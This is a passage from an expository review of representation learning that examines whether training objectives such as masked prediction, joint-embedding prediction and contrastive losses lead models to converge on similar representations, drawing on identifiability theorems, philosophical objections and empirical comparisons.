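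In joint-embedding prediction, the model might see the dog's body and predict the vectors for the region where its head should be. The dog's position and direction matter again because they determine what that region contains. The visible part of the image doesn't determine the exact blades of grass there. A pixel model must still output something for them, but here the target is a learned vector, so the encoder can lower the loss by leaving the blades out of it. It can also lower the loss by leaving out too much, and in the extreme case it collapses and produces the same vector for every input. What the model keeps therefore depends on the safeguard against collapse as well as the prediction task.

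### One sentence under two losses

In masked prediction, a model might have to predict the hidden word "keys" in the sentence "The keys on the table were mine." The word "were" shows that the missing noun is plural, and "on the table" suggests a small object. Training rewards vectors that carry such clues to both earlier and later words.

When a model trained on next-token prediction reads "The keys on the table were mine", its vector at "table" has to record something about "keys", three words back, because only the plural subject makes "were" more likely than "was". After "mine", whether the subject was plural matters only if it affects the text that follows, for instance if the next sentence begins with "They". The last vector has to hold what is useful for continuing the text, which need not be a summary of the sentence.

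Masked and next-token language models are both trained to predict words, so both losses reward attention to exact wording. "The keys on the table were mine" and "The keys on the table belonged to me" mean nearly the same thing, but a model must still predict "were" in one sentence and "belonged" in the other. If targets determine what models keep, these two kinds of language model should differ less from each other than an image model trained on pixels differs from one trained on captions.

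### LeCun's case for predicting representations

Yann LeCun applies this reasoning to world models in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A world model, in his sense, predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A machine with such a model can search for actions that lead to a goal before it acts.

He argues that text is an easy case because the vocabulary is finite and a model can output a probability for every word. Nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over all possible video frames, and much of a frame can't be predicted from earlier ones. He proposes learning a representation that omits the unpredictable details and making predictions within it. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature but ignores the position and velocity of every molecule. According to *Latent State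 Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), the representation then has to preserve what helps predict another representation instead of what helps rebuild the observation.

Under squared error, unpredictable detail adds a constant to the loss that no representation can reduce, so encoding it doesn't lower the loss. A model uses capacity on grass only where the visible pixels predict the hidden ones, as when a blade continues across the edge of a patch. This weakens the case against predicting pixels, which then depends on detail that is predictable but useless. Joint-embedding prediction doesn't automatically remove such detail, since it can be predictable in the learned representation too.

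Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a joint-embedding video encoder on more than a million hours of video by predicting the representations of masked segments. They then froze it and trained a second network, on less than 62 hours of robot video, to predict how actions change the representation. Given images of the goal, the system picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two labs that had supplied no training data. The representation evidently keeps enough information for that task, but this doesn't show that training the encoder to predict pixels would have lost that information.

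Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They showed models pairs of videos, one physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. They measured a model's "surprise" as the distance between its prediction and what came next. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, had higher surprise on the impossible video in 98% of the pairs from IntPhys, one of three benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The two models were trained on different data, however, so the objective may not explain the whole gap.

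Later models in this line replace the slowly updated target encoder with an explicit rule about the shape of the representation. LeJEPA adds a term that pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, which rules out collapse because a constant output has no spread. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to train a small world model directly from pixels, and probes could recover physical quantities from its representation.

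Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that in an idealised world this loss recovers the underlying variables up to a rotation or reflection. The variables, such as an object's position, are independent and Gaussian, and an unknown function turns them into observations. Between two views of the same scene, each variable $z$ changes to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

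where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. An entry of the representation that is linear in $z$ keeps the correlation $\rho$, while a quadratic component keeps only $\rho^2$ and a cubic one $\rho^3$. With $\rho = 0.9$ these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any distortion of the variables makes the two views harder to match. Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among the worlds they consider, only those with Gaussian variables give this guarantee. The result therefore depends on the world as well as on the loss.

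In their theorem every variable is equally predictable and the representation has room for all of them, so the model discards nothing. When there is less room, the same arithmetic shows which variables the model keeps. An entry that tracks a variable with correlation $\rho$ adds $2(1-\rho)$ to the loss. If one entry can track either an object's position, with $\rho = 0.95$, or the flicker of a lamp, with $\rho = 0.2$, position adds 0.1 to the loss and the flicker adds 1.6, so training favours position.

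### Absent, hard to read, or prominent

Saying that a model discards a detail can mean several things. The detail may be absent, so that inputs differing only in that detail get the same vector and no probe can recover the difference. It may be present but hard to read, because a flexible probe can recover it but a weighted sum can't, or because it is spread over several layers. Or it may be present but not prominent, accounting for little of the variation among the vectors. Prominent details affect the distances between vectors and which vectors are neighbours, and a simple probe can find them with few labels.

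Some models may not keep the direction a dog faces. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to rebuild pictures from a model's final vector alone. The generated objects faced both ways when the vectors came from models trained to match altered copies of an image, but kept their original direction when the vectors came from MAE.

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared video models and found that physical plausibility was hard to decode from them. They trained three kinds of probe to judge whether an event was possible. They counted a pair of similar videos as solved only if the probe got both right, so guessing independently on each video would solve 25% of pairs.

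| Probe | V-JEPA | VideoMAE-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the clip's average vector | 47.5% | 36.0% |
| Small network on the clip's average vector | 87.7% | 66.4% |
| Attention over all the clip's vectors | 95.0% | 89.9% |

VideoMAE-v2 is the pixel model that barely beat untrained networks in the surprise test, and these pairs come from the same three benchmark families as that test. Much of the information was in the model, but extracting it required about 3,000 labelled pairs and a probe strong enough that it may have learned part of the task itself. On a different benchmark, the original VideoMAE scored higher than every V-JEPA model with the strongest probe, though the results varied a lot between runs. The models again differed in training data.

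If the objective literally decides what a model keeps, other information must be absent from the model's vectors. The argument for this is strongest where a loss penalises keeping a detail, as copy matching does with direction. For pixel reconstruction, the reasoning suggests that detail is kept, since Balestriero and LeCun note that the vectors must stay as informative about the input as possible. A pixel model's likely weakness is that useful information is hard to read from its vectors or not prominent in them.

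A weaker version of the view says only that models trained on different objectives differ in how prominent they make the same information. Prominent information has more effect on the distances between vectors, which are used in nearest-neighbour search and in planning that looks for the action whose predicted outcome lies closest to the goal. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if a representation varies more in some directions than in others, there is always some task on which a linear probe with a penalty on large weights has more bias than it would with equal spread. Similarity scores also respond mainly to what is prominent, so a low score between two models doesn't show that either lacks information.

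### Where the two views make different predictions

Huh and colleagues expect the differences between representations learned under different objectives to shrink with scale. If the objective decides what a model keeps, those differences should persist between models matched in data, architecture and scale, even as the models grow. To test this decisively, researchers would need to change only the loss and repeat the comparison at several model sizes.

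Researchers can't always train models with different objectives on the same data. Image-text matching needs captions, which pixel reconstruction doesn't use, and the alterations in copy matching add human knowledge about what is irrelevant. A supporter of convergence can attribute any remaining difference between the models' representations to that extra information.

Shekhar and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the objective by keeping the network and training images the same. They found that MAE's representations were unlike those of two models trained to match altered copies of an image, but they used only one network size. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compares 64 vision models of many sizes. In that comparison, the objective mattered more than architecture or size for whether patterns of similarity between models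 carried over from one dataset to another, but the models didn't share training data.

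## The view that agreement says little about the world

Some researchers accept much of the measured agreement between models but deny that it shows the models are converging on reality. Two thermometers from the same factory may agree because both track the temperature or because both have the same fault, and no one can tell which from the readings alone.

### Agreement from a common cause

Today's models have a lot in common besides the world they describe. Rival companies train language models on overlapping parts of the public web, nearly all of them use the transformer (the network design behind BERT and GPT), and they compare results on the same benchmarks. If these similarities produce the agreement, the models would agree whatever the world is like, and a mistake repeated across the web could appear in all of them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) takes this position on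 language models, attributing the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics, partly because untrained networks already resemble one another.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to vision models and brains. In biology, an animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world it can sense and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. A model's depends on its architecture, training data and objective. Bosch and colleagues argue that the vision models in most comparisons share a human Umwelt, even when they seem very different, because people took the photographs, mostly of places where people live, and named the categories. The models and brains in these comparisons may therefore form one cluster of similar systems, and researchers have hardly looked outside it.

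On this account, a model can differ from the others without being worse, whereas in the Anna Karenina scenario a model that differs is worse. A network that recognises dog breeds detects different features from one that finds tumours, but neither is a worse model of the world.

Bosch and colleagues say the objective helps shape a representation, and they note that most comparisons cover only object classification and a few unsupervised objectives. But the common-cause argument doesn't depend on the objective mattering. If shared data and design are enough to make two models agree despite different losses, the loss has little influence. Someone can therefore reject the idea that models converge on reality and still believe that the objective hardly matters, at least for models as they are built now.

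Shared mistakes seem to be good evidence for a common cause, since an accurate picture of the world can't explain them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM benchmark questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly stated a link between them. If each question had four options, models guessing independently among the wrong ones would match a third of the time. The paper found more agreement on errors between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. This last result counts against the idea that models become alike by getting closer to the truth. However, the questions that accurate models miss may be the ones with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

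*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It names overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. But forecasters' errors can also correlate when their forecasts have no shared flaw. If an event had a 10% chance and then happened, three forecasters who correctly said 10% would all have the same error.

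### What would tell the two apart

If the world causes the agreement, it should persist when the data source or network design changes, as long as the models stay accurate. If shared data or network designs cause it, agreement should fall as these diverge, even when accuracy doesn't. Bosch and colleagues suggest testing this with less common network designs and with senses such as smell and echolocation. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, propose a simulated world that produces images, sounds and descriptions from factors the researchers control. Because the researchers would know the true factors, they could check whether models that agree are also right.

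*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, and others read the positions of its atoms in space. Agreement between these two groups, measured by a version of CKA restricted to neighbours, was higher than the best reported agreement between vision and language models. Models that predicted the energy of a material more accurately were also more similar to the best model. These results favour the view that the world causes the agreement, but the second covers only models trained to predict energy, so it doesn't test the effect of the objective.

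Other results of the study suggest that the agreement has a common cause. Training data shaped the representations more than architecture did. One model trained on small molecules learned representations far from those of nearly all the atom-based models trained on materials, including one with almost the same design. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models molecules unlike their training data, nearly all of them collapsed onto a similar representation that held little information. The models agreed less about which inputs were neighbours than they had on familiar materials, but the overall geometry of their representations agreed more. So models' representations can agree strongly even when they hold little information about the inputs.

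Supporters of convergence can point to the similarity between models and human brains, which *Representing Beauty* (2025) uses as its final reply to the common-cause argument. Brains aren't transformers and aren't trained on web datasets, so shared data and architecture are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shared human viewpoint could still contribute, because the test images are usually photographs that people took for other people to look at. Huh and colleagues themselves suggest that brains and models agree because they face similar tasks and data. Bosch and colleagues add that better models don't always match brains better.

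### What the mathematics compares

Several arguments published in 2026 would apply even if all these experiments favoured the world as the cause of convergence. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence and Huh and colleagues' mathematics, but argues that the Platonic conclusion doesn't follow from them. Similarity scores compare only how inputs relate to one another within each model, and the contrastive proof shows convergence only to pointwise mutual information (PMI), a co-occurrence statistic.

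That proof does not depend on what the events are. The step that carries PMI over from images to text would also let us rename the colours as musical notes. If notes occurred together as often as the corresponding colours do, the best vectors for the notes would have the same inner products as those for the colours. We therefore could not determine from the inner products alone whether the vectors represent colours or notes.

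*Reality and Practice* bases an alternative on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Wittgenstein observed that the things we call games may share no single feature, only overlapping resemblances. On this view, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and vision and language match because people use them together in a physical world that limits what they can do. The shared geometry reflects how people use words and images at one time. For example, "mouse" moved closer to "keyboard" once people had computers. That example fits both accounts, since the world had changed along with the language.

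### What a representation is about

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that similar structure can't show what a representation is about. It relies on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1987. Suppose some neurons in a vision model become active whenever it receives a picture of a dog, so we say that they represent dogs. Then a picture of a badly lit horse activates them too. Either the neurons represent dogs and the model made a mistake, or they represent "dog or badly lit horse" and it made none. The record of what activates them fits both descriptions.

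If a second model also grouped badly lit horses with dogs, the two could have a perfect similarity score, and both descriptions would still be possible for each model. Landau and Keren also cite the calibration by Gröger and colleagues, but correcting a score for chance wouldn't solve this problem.

One philosophical answer, teleosemantics, is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If its function is to detect dogs, then responding to a horse in the dark is an error. In early versions of the theory, functions came from evolution, which would exclude AI models. Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions that come from learning and design, and it takes into account how later parts of the system use the state.

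If Shea is right, the objective could matter even when similarity is perfect. Two models might place every picture at the same distances from one another but represent different things, because one uses its vectors to rebuild pixels and the other uses them to choose captions. Landau and Keren conclude, more mildly, that it may make little sense to ask what a representation is about without specifying a task. This argument uses "represent" in a richer sense than similarity studies do, where a representation is just a vector of numbers. It therefore challenges only the inference from agreement to a claim about the world, not the measured agreement itself.

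### A home in theories of meaning

Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that Huh and colleagues make together: that models share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They defend the first claim, reject the last and take no position on the others. Models can share a structure that isn't accurate, as the unfamiliar molecules show.

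Their main counterexample is the dragon. The English word "dragon" lies close to "serpent" and "monster", the same is true of the Portuguese words, and pictures of dragons lie close to pictures of serpents. The representations share this structure even though dragons don't exist. Some statements that seem to describe the world also depend on how we measure it. A rise from 5°C to 10°C doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 41 to 50, does not.

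They also use Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed before a certain date (2050 in their version) and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. We find "green" more natural, but Goodman showed that someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". So agreement between many models on our categories doesn't show that those categories are fundamental.

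Ramidi and Scharp explain the shared structure through metasemantics, the study of why expressions have the meanings they do. In their account, things that occur together in people's experience also occur together in what people write and photograph. They take an example from Søgaard, in which someone describing a hike is likely to use "mountain", "trail" and "camping". Photographs of the hike would show the same things. Models trained on either kind of data pick up the pattern, and the words have meaning because people who live in the world produced them.

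In this explanation, the data still reflect the world, but human experience filters what they record about it. For example, cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, and image compression discards details that people rarely notice. The disagreement with Huh and colleagues is therefore narrower than the reference to Plato suggests. The two accounts differ most over systems with other senses or surroundings, because a structure shaped by human experience might not fit them.

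Ramidi and Scharp also suspect that training methods add some of the agreement. Contrastive losses spread vectors over the surface of a sphere, which could make separately trained models easier to map onto each other whatever their data. If so, some of the agreement among contrastive models would come from their shared objective, and comparing them would overstate how much of it comes from the world.

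### The modest reading

Huh and colleagues leave room for a more modest version of their claim, writing that an event can be treated as "any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning". Landau and Keren likewise grant that the hypothesis could be limited to the claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Most of the objections above don't apply to this version. Drawings of dragons, for example, are observations, and the people who draw them are part of what generates the data. But this version is much weaker, because it no longer predicts agreement between models whose observations come from different sources.

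Huh and colleagues' proof doesn't establish that the objective hardly matters, because the same data has many statistics and a training task selects among them. Suppose a lamp alternates between red and green every second, and a contrastive model treats observations at most one second apart as a pair. Under Huh and colleagues' definition, each observation also pairs with itself. Each red moment then pairs with one red (itself) and two greens, so red and green co-occur 4/3 as often as chance, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the natural log of that ratio, is 0.29. If the window is two seconds, each red moment pairs with three reds and two greens, so the ratio falls to 4/5 and the PMI to −0.22. The two models see the same lamp, but red and green are similar in the first and dissimilar in the second. Large models may be trained on so many tasks that such choices average out, but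 the proof doesn't show that they do.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe more precisely what models might share and what might vary. They write the representation of an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

where $Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the input has, and is the same for every model. $M(X)$ gives each attribute a weight, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, the columns of $A$ are the directions that stand for the attributes, and $\eta$ is noise. The weights and directions can depend on the objective.

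Two models can record the same attributes of a photograph but place different photographs nearest to it. For example, two models might represent photographs of a dog on grass, a dog on a sofa and a football on grass, with perpendicular attribute directions and no noise. If one model gives the object a weight of 0.8 and the setting 0.6, the dog on grass has a similarity of 0.64 with the other dog and 0.36 with the football. If the other model swaps the weights, the football becomes the nearest neighbour.

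Here the first photograph shares one attribute with each of the others, so the weights determine which of them it is closest to. Bangachev and colleagues prove that inputs that share enough attributes are close in every model if the noise is small, the directions are nearly perpendicular and the weights stay within limits. They also broke vectors from many models into sparse features, which often agreed more across modalities than the original vectors did. Their account supports a shared structure, but the objective can still affect which inputs look most alike.

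Shi and colleagues prove a related result for two idealised learners with different contrastive objectives. With large samples, the learners agree on the order of distances but not on their values, because each learns the same relation through a different increasing function. The choice of objective would then hardly affect neighbour overlap but could affect CKA. The result holds only if both learn the same relation, which the two lamp models don't. They also report that several of their predictions failed for trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

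## Whether different objectives have the same optimum

Huh and colleagues' argument from model size works only if different objectives have nearly the same optimum, which they assume without proving. The existing theorems are narrower. Some cover two runs that minimise the same loss, which is already hard because one loss can have many optima. Others relate one loss to another, under conditions that ordinary training only partly meets.

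### Two models with the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that pick a target $y$ from a set of candidates $S$ with the formula

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'\in S}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector the model computes for the input just before its output, $g(y)$ is a vector for the candidate, and both have $M$ entries. GPT has this form, with the preceding text as $x$ and the next token as $y$. So does BERT, with the text around a gap as $x$ and the missing token as $y$. In contrastive predictive coding, the method that introduced InfoNCE, the candidates are one match and many mismatches.

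Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such models give every candidate the same probability for every input, their vectors satisfy $f'(x) = A f(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that does not depend on the input. Each entry of one model's vector is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the entries of the other's. This property is called linear identifiability.

The proof starts with any two candidates, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both models give them the same ratio of probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels in that ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

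$$\big(g'(y_1)-g'(y_2)\big)^\top f'(x) = \big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)^\top f(x)$$

This is one linear equation for the unknown vector $f'(x)$. With $M$ pairs of candidates there are $M$ equations, which is enough to solve for all $M$ entries if none of the equations follows from the others. Roeder and colleagues call this requirement the diversity condition, and it takes at least $M+1$ candidates. Language models meet it easily, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and vectors of around a thousand entries. A classifier with ten categories and 512 entries per vector cannot meet it. The theorem also requires both models to have vectors of the same size. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) cites a later proof by Marconato and colleagues that drops the diversity condition but establishes a looser relation between the two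 models.

A linear map can still change which inputs are neighbours. If a model places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first input's nearest neighbour is the second. Multiplying the first entry of every $f(x)$ by 10 and dividing the first entry of every $g(y)$ by 10 leaves every probability the same, but it moves the second input to (10, 0), so the third becomes the first input's nearest neighbour. A linear probe can do equally well on both models because its weights can undo the scaling.

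The theorem holds approximately for real models in small cases. Roeder and colleagues trained two word models on the same text, each with two entries per vector. When they fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, the two sets nearly coincided. They also report that representations matched more closely under a linear map with more data, larger networks and longer training.

The theorem is of little use for comparing different objectives, because it requires both models to predict the same thing from the same input. BERT and GPT use the same formula, but their tasks differ because BERT also sees the words after the one it is predicting. Their probabilities should therefore differ even if both models are perfect.

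### Nearly the same predictions

Two trained models never match exactly, so Nielsen and colleagues asked whether a near match is enough. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

averaged over inputs. It is zero when the predictions are identical. They proved that it can be as small as one likes while no linear map comes close to matching the representations.

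Two models can have a very small KL divergence and still have different representations, because KL divergence almost ignores candidates to which both models give very low probability, while the proof of linear identifiability relies on the ratios between those probabilities. Suppose two models are given a picture of a cat and both give "cat" a probability of about 0.9999. Model A gives "truck" a probability of $10^{-4}$ and "horse" $10^{-8}$, and model B does the reverse. The KL divergence is only 0.0009. But the log ratio of truck to horse is 9.2 in A and −9.2 in B, so A places the cat much nearer the trucks than the horses, and B does the opposite.

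Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models with similar outputs but unrelated representations. They shuffled which candidate each vector $g(y)$ belonged to and moved each group of inputs along with its candidate, so that the group kept its correct answer but got new neighbours. When they lengthened the candidate vectors from 3 to 18, both models became more confident and the KL divergence between their outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The correlation between their representations, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match, stayed near 0.001. So if each training input has exactly one correct label, two models can both have almost no loss and still have unrelated representations.

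Something similar happened in networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, while in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the same kind of correlation score was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is not small. The networks also represented each picture with only two numbers, which leaves little room to place ten categories.

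Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance between predictions, which compares log probabilities and so fully accounts for unlikely candidates. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the length of the representation vectors. Since dissimilarity is at most 1, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for vectors of two numbers and 0.0005 for vectors of a thousand. The CIFAR-10 networks' predictions were not close enough for the bound to apply.

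In a small artificial classification task, wider networks were closer to one another by this stricter distance and had more similar representations. This supports the idea that capacity helps models converge, although the networks were at most 256 units wide and were all trained on the same objective. The theorems cover only the last layer, and nobody has a comparable result for the earlier layers, which many similarity studies include.

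### How a training run picks its distances

Linear identifiability leaves the matrix $A$ undetermined, and distances between vectors depend on $A$. Shi and colleagues worked out what determines it in a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input $x$ to a shorter vector $Ex$, reconstructs the input as $WEx$, and is trained to minimize the squared error. Replacing $E$ with $VE$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $V$, again leaves the output unchanged. The loss therefore has infinitely many optima, with different distances between the vectors $Ex$.

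Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the quantity

$$C = EE^\top - W^\top W$$

never changes during training. It measures how unevenly size is divided between the encoder and the decoder, and the random starting values fix it. Each run therefore ends at an optimum with the imbalance it started with. Compared with a balanced model, a direction with imbalance $\lambda$ has its squared distances multiplied by

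$$\frac{\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4}}{2}$$

Imbalances of 0, 1.5 and −1.5 give factors of 1, 2 and 0.5. Two inputs that differ along the second direction would then be four times as far apart, in squared distance, as two that differ by the same amount along the third.

More data doesn't remove this effect, because two runs with independent random starts have a CKA below 1 with probability one for any training set size. Weight decay removes it. Among encoders and decoders that give the same output, the penalty on large parameters is smallest when the two are balanced, so every optimum has the same distances between representations. Using the same weights for the encoder and the decoder also removes the effect, and starting from very small weights nearly removes it.

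In simulations, Shi and colleagues compared pairs of runs trained on separate samples. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size agreed on neighbours, relative distances or CKA within the tolerances set in advance. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

Shi and colleagues also tested the idea on image networks with a linear output layer, using CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificially generated images. With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours and relative distances, as predicted. From their extension of the theory, they had expected agreement on neighbours to be unreliable without weight decay, but all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours.

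If a masked model and a contrastive model have a CKA of 0.8, some of the gap from 1 may also appear between two runs of the masked model. Researchers can attribute only the remainder to the difference in objectives.

### Contrastive learning without mismatched pairs

Methods that train a model to match altered copies of an image differ mainly in how they prevent collapse, where every image gets the same vector. Contrastive methods push the vectors of different images apart. Others, such as VICReg and Barlow Twins, discourage the entries of the vector from varying together, so that each entry carries different information.

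Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*, showed how close the two approaches are. Put the vectors for a batch of images in a table $K$ with one column per image and one row per entry. Let $L_c$ be the sum of squared inner products between different columns, which stands for the contrastive penalty. Let $L_{nc}$ be the same sum for different rows, which stands for the other penalty. Then

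$$L_{nc} + \sum_{\text{rows}}\lVert \text{row}\rVert^4 = L_c + \sum_{\text{columns}}\lVert \text{column}\rVert^4$$

The identity holds for any table, because the squared entries of $K^\top K$ and $KK^\top$ have the same sum. If all rows have one fixed length and all columns have one fixed length, the two extra sums are constants, so lowering one penalty is the same as lowering the other.

Without that condition, the penalties can differ. If a model gives two images the same vector, (1, 0), then $L_c$ is 2 because the two columns are identical, while $L_{nc}$ is 0 because the second row is all zeros. The extra sums, 4 for the rows and 2 for the columns, account for the difference. Only the contrastive penalty discourages this collapse, so VICReg adds a term that keeps every entry varying across images.

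Most methods fix the length of the rows or of the columns but not both. Garrido and colleagues proved limits on how much the two penalties can differ in that case, and they attribute the remaining differences between methods mainly to optimisation and implementation. SimCLR, a contrastive method, doesn't fit the framework exactly because its loss doesn't square the similarities. A variant that fits because it uses their absolute values scored 68.71% on ImageNet with a linear probe, compared with 68.61% for SimCLR.

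The identity connects contrastive learning with only part of the joint-embedding family. I-JEPA relies on its slowly updated target encoder to avoid collapse, so it minimises neither penalty. The identity also applies to the output of the small network that researchers remove after training, so it doesn't guarantee that the representations they keep are the same.

### Masked images as hidden pairs

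Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *How Mask Matters*, linked the masked autoencoder (MAE) to contrastive learning. Suppose the visible part of one photograph shows a dog's head, the visible part of another shows a dog's back, and the same hidden patch of grass could complete either. A model that predicts this patch from both inputs has to give them similar outputs. Zhang and colleagues treat two visible parts as a pair if they share a possible hidden part. They prove that

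$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} \;\ge\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_1)^\top h(x_1^+)\big] - \varepsilon + \text{const}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_1^+$ are such a pair and $h$ is the whole model, including the decoder that rebuilds the pixels. A low reconstruction loss therefore implies that paired inputs have similar outputs.

The proof assumes that any reasonable decoder can be paired with an encoder so that together they rebuild an ordinary, unmasked input with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues think this is likely to hold because deep networks are good at copying their input. To draw conclusions about the representation from the decoder's output, they also assume that the decoder never stretches or shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (2023) objects to the reliance on assumptions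 and offers a more local reading, in which MAE aligns the features of the same patch under different masks.

The inequality goes only one way, so aligned pairs don't guarantee a low reconstruction loss. A model that gives every input the same output aligns its pairs perfectly, but its reconstruction loss is at least the variance of the hidden patches, which is large. The two losses therefore need not have the same optimum. Zhang and colleagues also found that MAE's vectors are concentrated in a few directions. When they added a term that spreads the vectors out, as contrastive losses do, linear probes became considerably more accurate. That improvement would be surprising if MAE already had the contrastive optimum.

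Even if their losses were exactly equivalent, copy matching and masking would pair views differently. Copy matching often pairs an image with its mirror image, while masking pairs two views only if the same hidden patch fits both. As in the lamp example, different pairs can lead to different representations under the same loss.

### Two contrastive losses on the same pairs

The theorem by Shi and colleagues on two idealised learners removes that difference, because both learners get the same pairs and only the loss changes. One uses InfoNCE. The other uses the spectral contrastive loss, which for a pair $a, b$ with inner product $s$ contributes

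$$-2\,P_{\text{co}}(a,b)\,s + P(a)P(b)\,s^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $s = P_{\text{co}}(a,b)/\big(P(a)P(b)\big)$, so the best inner product under the spectral loss is the co-occurrence ratio. InfoNCE learns the logarithm of this ratio, the pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. In the earlier example, red and orange co-occur four times as often as they would by chance, so the spectral loss gives them a score of 4 and InfoNCE gives them $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, plus the constant.

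In the idealised world of the theorem there are finitely many inputs. A fixed table of cosine similarities $K_\star$ determines which inputs occur together: the co-occurrence ratio of two inputs is proportional to $e^{K_\star/t}$, with the temperature $t$ setting how fast it falls off. With enough data, the InfoNCE learner recovers $K_\star$. The spectral learner, after its vectors are scaled to length 1, ends up with $e^{(K_\star-1)/t}$. If $D$ is the squared distance between two inputs for the first learner, the squared distance for the second is

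$$g_t(D) = 2\big(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\big)$$

With $t = 0.5$ this becomes $2(1-e^{-D})$, which gives the following values.

| Cosine similarity, InfoNCE | Squared distance, InfoNCE | Squared distance, spectral loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.26 |

The distances are in the same order in both columns, so every input has the same nearest neighbours under both losses. But the largest squared distance is five times the smallest under InfoNCE and only about 3.5 times under the spectral loss, because the formula compresses large distances.

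Simulations of this idealised world confirmed the pattern. With 256 inputs, the CKA between the two learners settled at about 0.86. None of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the exact order of all distances among eight inputs after $2^{28}$ examples (about 270 million), but 94 did after $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion).

The prediction failed in trained networks. Shi and colleagues trained 64 networks with InfoNCE and 64 with the spectral loss on CIFAR-5m images, and none of the 64 pairs with different losses agreed even on neighbours. At 500,000 images, the neighbour overlap was 0.31 between networks with different losses, compared with 0.72 between two InfoNCE networks and 0.64 between two spectral networks. If networks trained with the two losses had learned the same order of distances, a smooth increasing curve like $g_t$ should have accounted for the difference between them. Such a curve explained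 only 15% of what remained after the best straight-line fit.

These networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their vectors had 128 entries, far fewer than the number of images, and training confined the spectral vectors to a sphere. Each altered copy also had only one match, the other copy of the same image, and Shi and colleagues prove that in this case InfoNCE has no optimum of the kind the theorem needs. But ordinary contrastive training is often set up similarly, so the failure is probably a better guide to practice than the theorem.

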